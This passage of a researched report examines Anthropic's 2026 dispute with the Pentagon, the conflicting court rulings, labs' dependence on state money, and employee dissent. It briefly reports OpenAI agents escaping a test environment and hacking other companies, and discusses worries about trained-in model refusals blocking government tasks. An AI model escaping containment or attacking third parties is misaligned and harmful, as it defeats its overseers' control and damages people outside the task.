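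No one seems to have published a count of the companies' research topics before and after they changed their rules, and such a count would miss any research they keep secret. Direct military funding is unlikely to have had much effect yet, since even the full $200 million would be small compared with what these companies spend on research. Any larger effect would probably come through the models they adapt for military customers and the staff they hire to work with those customers. Caroline Zier, who now leads OpenAI's national-security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense.

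## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept two limits on military work after the Pentagon threatened it, while OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened theirs without a public threat. In February and March 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude AI models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from specified contracts. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

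The fullest account of the events is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she based her chronology on facts the government did not dispute.

### What Anthropic already did for the military

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, with looser rules than those for commercial customers. Permitted uses included foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received one of the Pentagon's four AI agreements.

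Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also adopted the security framing. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

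Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Amodei gave different reasons for each. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, and a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him, because the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

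He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic was thus willing to direct some of its research towards a kind of weapon it would not yet supply.

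### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into all its AI contracts, so the demand was a general policy.

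Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email from December to early March, while both sides argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. A senior official told Axios, in remarks quoted by Scientific American, that the government would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

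Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

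Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. A supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, so the threats are not strictly contradictory, but a government that expected sabotage from a supplier would be unlikely to want to force it to keep supplying.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence.

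The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about what the armed forces do belong to elected leaders and the officers they command, within limits set by Congress and the courts. On this view, a supplier that imposes stricter limits takes some of those decisions for itself. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, but an officer under missile attack could not wait for an answer.

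The Pentagon also argues that it needs to know how its equipment will behave. Anthropic's training influences which requests the models refuse, and nobody can fully inspect the result, so a future version might refuse an order in combat. Michael added that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

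Choosing another supplier would not fully solve the problem, because defence contractors build Claude into their own products. On 20 November Michael asked on CNBC, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview, in which he also complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record, and Amodei had listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude.

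These are good reasons for the Pentagon to want a supplier without such limits, at least for weapons, but they do not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for non-military work.

### The California rulings

The government had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One case, before Lin in San Francisco, challenged the designation made under a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The other challenged a second designation, made under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law lets an excluded supplier take its challenge to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

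On 26 March Lin (2026) suspended the actions that Anthropic had challenged in her court but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

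In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". No one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in the two years that Anthropic's limits had been in force.

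She also found that the 2010 law did not fit Anthropic's conduct. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system, and Congress had in mind covert acts such as hiding malicious code. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not contest the company's evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then relied on the risk of Anthropic tampering with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

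The procedure was also defective. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Nobody recorded what less drastic measures the department had considered, and Anthropic had no chance to correct the technical mistakes beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. The company lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

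### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the three judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

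On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He pointed to restrictions trained into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported these quotations.

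Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the majority had left contractors a choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the 2018 law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

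Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that criticises the ruling, shows where the majority parted from Lin:

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| What risk does the law cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" (2010 law) | A person sabotaging or "otherwise" manipulating a product (2018 law) |
| Does it require malice? | Yes, in effect | No |
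| Is Claude a special risk? | No more than any other opaque AI model | Yes, since Anthropic could influence it through training and updates |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Could it have heard Anthropic first? | Yes, as it showed no urgency | No, as war with Iran began within days |

### Which court had the better argument

The two courts interpreted different laws, so both readings could be correct. Their findings about the technology also conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, as Lin found, but it can influence what the model refuses before delivering it, as Katsas argued.

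There is little evidence that this had caused trouble. The best-documented refusals in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

The courts cannot both be right about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum is a strong point in favour of Katsas's explanation. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused his contract term, and he did not ask Amodei to stop talking to the press. Lin answered that nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also noted that the government later said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term would not have removed the risk.

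The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, but not the government-wide ban or the attempted boycott by contractors. The desire to make an example of Anthropic explains both. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge because it is narrower and concerns the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, and under that reading it seems that it would.

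### The case since September

For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business. Contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. It is unclear whether government work includes office tasks such as payroll.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

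Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear this one, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

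The government kept working with Anthropic during the lawsuits. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency was using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the contract talks collapsed. Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI.

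### Rivals, employees and other supporters

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. On paper, the agreement included limits on the same two subjects, so the Pentagon was evidently willing to mention them in a contract. But OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day it gained from his loss, but the wording of OpenAI's limit gives his complaint some support.

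Other AI companies also promoted their models for defence and classified work, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary.

Some employees of other AI companies sided with Anthropic. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's on the military's use of Google's Gemini models (Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)). Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a court brief that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology among the people who understand it best.

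Trade associations for government contractors supported Anthropic for more commercial reasons. They told Lin that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and feared that the government could treat them the same way without any findings. The associations wanted predictable procurement, and their support did not commit them to Anthropic's views on surveillance or weapons.

Civil-liberties groups from different political traditions supported Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a professional association of First Amendment lawyers joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April records that former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief in that court. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump sided with the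 government and urged the full court not to rehear the case. It cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

### What refusal cost

Anthropic's most direct loss was its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the government later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The two statements may refer to different contracts.

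Civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. One business partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about staying.

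Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking a court's protection, but the government did not rebut it.

Anthropic may have avoided most of that loss, because Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon agreement was worth about 0.25% of that sum. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose the contract, but its success after March does not show that it could have afforded the full penalty.

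### How far Anthropic resisted

Anthropic needed no pressure to work for the military, so its early conduct looks more like self-mobilisation than acquiescence. When the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use, the company compromised by giving up most of its limits. On Oliver's scale, it moved to defiance only over the last two limits, first by refusing in public and then by suing. Amodei's essay and interviews may also have been an attempt to change the demand, which would be manipulation on the same scale, and the Pentagon certainly took them that way.

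Anthropic conceded most of what the Pentagon wanted and still received a designation that, according to Lawfare, the government had publicly used only once before. That case involved a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The severity of the penalty evidently did not depend on how much military work Anthropic refused. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits of its own, so limiting its restrictions to two did not make Anthropic's position more acceptable.

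The refusal has preserved Anthropic's rules, but it does not prevent the Pentagon from using another company's models for the same purposes. There is little sign that the dispute changed Anthropic's research, though it may have a larger effect on other companies. Lin concluded that the government meant to deter AI companies and defence contractors from criticising it, and executives who watched this case may decide not to ask for limits on how their models are used.

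## Conditions that separate the historical cases from today's AI labs

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had many other customers and could sue the government. Several institutions in the earlier cases had one or neither of these advantages. The table compares the nine cases on eight conditions that might explain how far each institution adjusted. "State money" covers all government funding. "Status" means the prestige, influence or growth an institution could expect from cooperating, and "courts and press" means whether objectors could realistically turn to the courts or the press. The ratings are rough judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several by a step.

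| Case | State money | Other funders or employers | Legal compulsion | Secrecy | Belief in the threat | Gains in status | Organised dissent | Courts and press | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Wilhelm Society | High | Some | High | Some | High | High | Low | Low | Acquiescence and self-mobilisation |
| Atomic bomb project | High | Some | Some | High | High until 1944 | High | Some | Low | Self-mobilisation, then mostly acquiescence |
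| Cold War physics and MIT | High | Low | Low | Some | Some | High | High by 1969 | High | Acquiescence, then compromise |
| Cryptographers | Some | High | Some | Low | Low | Low | Some | High | Defiance and compromise |
| Psychologists' association | Low | High | Low | Some | Some | High | Some | High | Acquiescence, reversed in 2015 |
| University AI research | Some | Some | Some | Low | Some | Some | Some | High | Acquiescence, some avoidance |
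| AI safety institutes | High | Low | High | Some | Some | Some | Low | High | Acquiescence |
| AI companies' rule changes | Low | High | Low | Some | Some | Some | Some | High | Acquiescence and self-mobilisation |
| Anthropic | Low | High | High | Some | High | Some | Some | High | Compromise, then defiance |

All four institutions or fields that depended heavily on state money largely went along with the state. The psychologists' association and the AI companies also went along, though they got little of their income from the state. Financial dependence may therefore be enough to produce acquiescence, but it isn't necessary.

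The prospect of gaining status fits the psychologists' case better. All four groups that stood to gain much status cooperated, while the cryptographers, who had the least to gain, conceded little.

Legal compulsion is a poor predictor of whether an institution will comply. The psychologists gave way without it, while Anthropic held out despite a severe penalty. The government penalised Anthropic after it refused, so heavy compulsion can result from resistance as well as cause compliance. Belief in the threat does not guarantee compliance either, since Anthropic's chief executive believed in it and still refused two uses.

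Both of the clearest resisters had access to independent courts and a free press, but so did five groups that mostly complied. Courts seem to help only when someone is willing to use them and can pay the legal costs. Stanford promised to defend Hellman, and Anthropic could afford to sue.

### Why nine famous cases cannot prove a cause

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them and someone kept the documents. An institution that turned down a defence ministry and carried on as before is unlikely to have had a book written about it. Looking only at the well-known cases can therefore suggest a pattern where none exists.

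Suppose governments ask 100 institutions for help and offer 50 of them a gain in status. In each group of 50, 20 agree and 30 refuse, so the offer makes no difference. Historians then write about ten of the 100. They choose six that agreed after an offer, because ambition makes a good story, one that agreed without an offer, and three that refused without one. In this sample, every institution that received an offer agreed, and three quarters of the others refused, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the offer of status determined whether institutions agreed.

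There are also too few cases. Even if each of the eight conditions could only be present or absent, they could combine in 256 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of those combinations. The cases are not independent either, because eight of the nine are wholly or partly American, and many of the bomb project's physicists went on to lead Cold War physics.

Close comparisons within a case are better evidence than the table. The best example is the psychiatrists, who had less status to gain than the psychologists and refused. This is only one comparison, but it supports the status explanation more strongly than the other eight rows do.

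### How much the labs depend on defence money

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract at $200 million, which was a ceiling spread over two years. Full payment would have averaged $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

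$100 million ÷ $65 billion = about 0.15 per cent

Anthropic was smaller when it refused in February, but even at a quarter of that revenue the share would have been only about 0.6 per cent. In 1954, defence-related agencies provided 98 per cent of the money for academic physics research. To depend on the Pentagon to the same degree, a lab with revenue of $65 billion would need almost $64 billion a year from it, more than 600 times what the contract could have paid. (The comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of a company's sales and the other a share of a discipline's research funds.)

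Most of the money in AI is private, but the federal part of it looks much more like funding in the 1950s. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), a workshop paper that urges AI researchers to refuse military money, cites a finding that the Defense Department accounted for 95 per cent of federal AI funding in 2023. The same finding puts the department's total at about $4.3 billion in "potential value", which presumably counts contracts at their maximum value.

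Smaller AI companies also seem to depend little on the Pentagon, though the evidence is older. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed 111 people at AI firms. Twenty-three per cent had never carried out a defence contract, and for another 26 per cent such contracts made up about a tenth of their business.

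### Leverage that does not need a contract

A government can seriously harm a lab even if it buys little from it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that export controls suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for weeks, and that officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Suspending a company's models could cost it more than losing a contract. A company with annualised revenue of $65 billion takes in about $5 billion in four weeks. If the suspended models brought in a fifth of that, a four-week suspension would cost the company $1 billion, five times the value of the Pentagon agreement. The supply-chain-risk designation had a similar effect, since Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars from customers who also worked for the military.

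Labs also need the government's consent to build the very large data centres where they train their models. These require permits, connections to the electricity grid and sometimes federal land. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for these projects, but officials can usually delay permits too. The government also decides which countries may receive advanced American chips, so a lab that wants to build abroad may need its approval. There is no known case of officials holding up a lab's permits or chips to win a concession on military use. But a lab that expects to need many approvals has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant them.

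Emergency powers go further. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made companies report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. It is doubtful that the Act allows this, and no court has had to decide.

Such a step would probably be unpopular. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, in which 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 per cent supported it. Opposition on this scale would not stop a determined president, especially in wartime.

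Physicists in the 1950s lacked the diverse income that protects today's labs, but they also sold no products that an export order could take off the market. Today's labs depend much less on the state as a customer but are more exposed to its regulation.

### What workers can do

In the 1950s, physicists were so scarce that American officials called them a "tool of war" to stockpile. Top AI researchers are also scarce. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Managers know that researchers with such offers can leave if they dislike their company's military work.

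Most employees are easier to replace. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, later rising to about 1,000. Google's parent company has more than doubled its workforce since the Project Maven protest of 2018, and the share of employees who signed fell from just under 5 per cent then to about 0.5 per cent. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

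A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons for the difference. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and companies now think AI may replace some engineers. Google also shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind added that many colleagues did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly told them, which partly explains the low number of signatures.

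The contract seems to leave employees little to enforce. It says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

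Workers had tried to stop the companies from accepting the Pentagon's terms one after another. In February, two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse them (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026)). In a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees argued that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The strategy worked anyway, and OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted similar terms. Each new agreement made it easier for the next company to say that it was only doing what its rivals did.

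Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the employees who backed Anthropic in court in March, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). His support did not stop Google from signing its own agreement about seven weeks later.

Shares make up much of a lab employee's pay, and they can make it easier or harder to resign on principle. Someone who has sold shares worth millions can afford to leave, while someone whose shares have not yet vested would lose them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists revealed it.

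Security clearances also weaken workers. Employees with clearances know what the military does with a model but cannot tell their colleagues, who are left protesting about work they cannot see. Foreign citizens usually cannot get a clearance, and their right to stay in the country may depend on their job. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a similar point about universities, where foreign students and early-career researchers risk more by protesting than tenured professors do.

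### What AI professionals think of defence work

Whether workers would use their leverage depends on what they think of defence work, and most surveys of their views are old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 164 AI professionals in 2019. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the results with a 2021 survey of 1,178 software engineers by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation.

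In the CSET survey, 38 per cent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 per cent felt neutral. CSET concludes that most were willing, which is right only if neutral respondents count as willing. The engineers RAND surveyed were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Anthropic later refused to allow that use and one other, so its position on unsupervised lethal force was close to the majority view among these engineers.

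About 1 per cent of the people invited to each survey answered, so those who did may not be representative. CSET's 2020 report on the first survey also found that people who knew the Defense Department better tended to be more positive about working for it. They may have grown more positive as they learned about it, or people who already liked the military may have sought out defense jobs. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, another older survey, found machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics.

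Executives seem to worry less. About three quarters of Bowne's respondents had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, though the true figure may be lower because he was serving in the armed forces at the time and did not draw a random sample. The 15 people he interviewed complained much more about slow and complicated contracts than about ethics. Some worried about lethal uses of their products, but mainly because of what customers might think. Contracting problems may have kept more AI companies away from the military than ethical objections did.

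*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey, covering 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who have published AI papers. When asked how governments should change their AI funding, they strongly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The survey also asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 0.2 per cent of the answers mentioned international competition or conflict.

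That contrasts sharply with the physicists of 1939, many of whom feared a German bomb. The survey may understate fear of China, since someone worried about China's army could have answered "malicious use", the most common worry at 10.6 per cent. The respondents are also a poor guide to the labs, because 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. They completed the survey in the summer of 2024, and no survey since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic seems to have asked lab employees about defence work.

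### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that it came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI progress.

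The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement it covers calls only for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree about much else. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the signatory list made on the first day, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

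The statement is weak evidence of workers' power over their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement also does not mention military use. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names from a request that their executives supported, which suggests that many lab employees feel exposed when speaking publicly.

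Dissent in today's AI labs can be organised across rival companies within days. Szilard needed weeks to collect 70 signatures in one laboratory, and the army then kept his petition secret for 13 years. The physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 acted without the government, but the dissenting AI researchers want it involved from the start because they think competition prevents them from restraining themselves. If the government agrees, officials will get better tools for monitoring the labs, which they could use for purposes other than safety.

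### Chinese labs and universities

Chinese labs face several of the same conditions in a stronger form. Since 2015 China has had a national strategy of military-civil fusion, which aims to share civilian technology with the armed forces and military research with civilian industry. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A company that refused would have no independent court to turn to, and its employees could not count on the press to report their objections.

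The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and Chinese law obliges companies to accommodate one. A party committee in a private technology company gives officials a way to learn what is happening and make their wishes known, though it does not normally run the business. State-linked funds have also bought stakes of about 1 per cent in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. As with the American contracts, the small percentage understates the state's influence, because the ByteDance stake came with a board seat.

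The Chinese government restricts some AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports said that some employees of the AI lab DeepSeek had handed over their passports. These restrictions make it harder to take a job abroad, which is one of the main ways researchers can refuse work they object to.

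There is good evidence that some Chinese civilian institutions cooperate with the military. Seven universities under the industry ministry, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have specialised in defence research for decades. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined almost 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were the leading suppliers, but many newer private companies and civilian universities also won contracts.

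The evidence about the best-known labs is weaker. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Zhipu, saying it was helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations, but the government did not publish its evidence. The accusation may be true, but the US government was also trying to limit a competitor.

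Some facts suggest distance between DeepSeek and the Chinese state. A hedge fund, not the state, paid for DeepSeek's early work. The licence for its early models prohibited military use "in any way", although the company later adopted a standard licence without that restriction. OpenAI and Google dropped similar written limits, and outsiders know even less about DeepSeek's reasons than about theirs. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argues that American officials often mistake the strategy's ambitions for its results, and that China's military has had trouble working with private companies.

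The rules that Chinese labs deal with every day mostly concern civilian matters. In the policy texts that Guo and Zhang analysed, the most influential terms concerned generated content and how to label it. "Filing", the registration of a service with the authorities, was also among the words most closely associated with *anquan*. A lab that needs the state's permission to offer a chatbot has a strong reason to cooperate on other matters, even without an explicit military request. But Guo and Zhang studied civilian policy documents, which would not contain military requests even if labs received them.

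Once a lab has published a model for anyone to download, the army can use it without asking, as researchers linked to the Chinese army did with Meta's Llama. Military use of a Chinese model therefore does not prove that its makers cooperated. A lack of public protest also does not prove that they agreed, just as it did not in Germany in the 1930s.

### What would make American labs more like the historical cases

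Classified training would probably change the most conditions at once. Companies now train their models as commercial products and then supply versions to the military. If the government classified the training itself, researchers would need clearances, and many of those born abroad would have to leave the work. The rest would be in a position close to that of the scientists at Los Alamos, unable to publish, describe their objections to a journalist or freely take what they knew to a rival company.

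Nationalisation, or a single state-run project, would also make AI labs financially dependent on the government. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as humans across all domains. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. According to Max, commercial labs answer to regulators and the public, whereas a state programme answers to its own government and works under administrative secrecy.

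Some critics of the proposal take the Chinese threat seriously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it before it succeeded. The government could also gain much of the same control without owning the labs outright. It could take minority stakes, as it did with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, or use emergency law to compel companies to supply the military. A lab would then still have private shareholders but could no longer refuse the government's demands.

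Courts could also become less useful to the labs. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic stands, a company may count as a supply-chain risk for building its own limits into a model.

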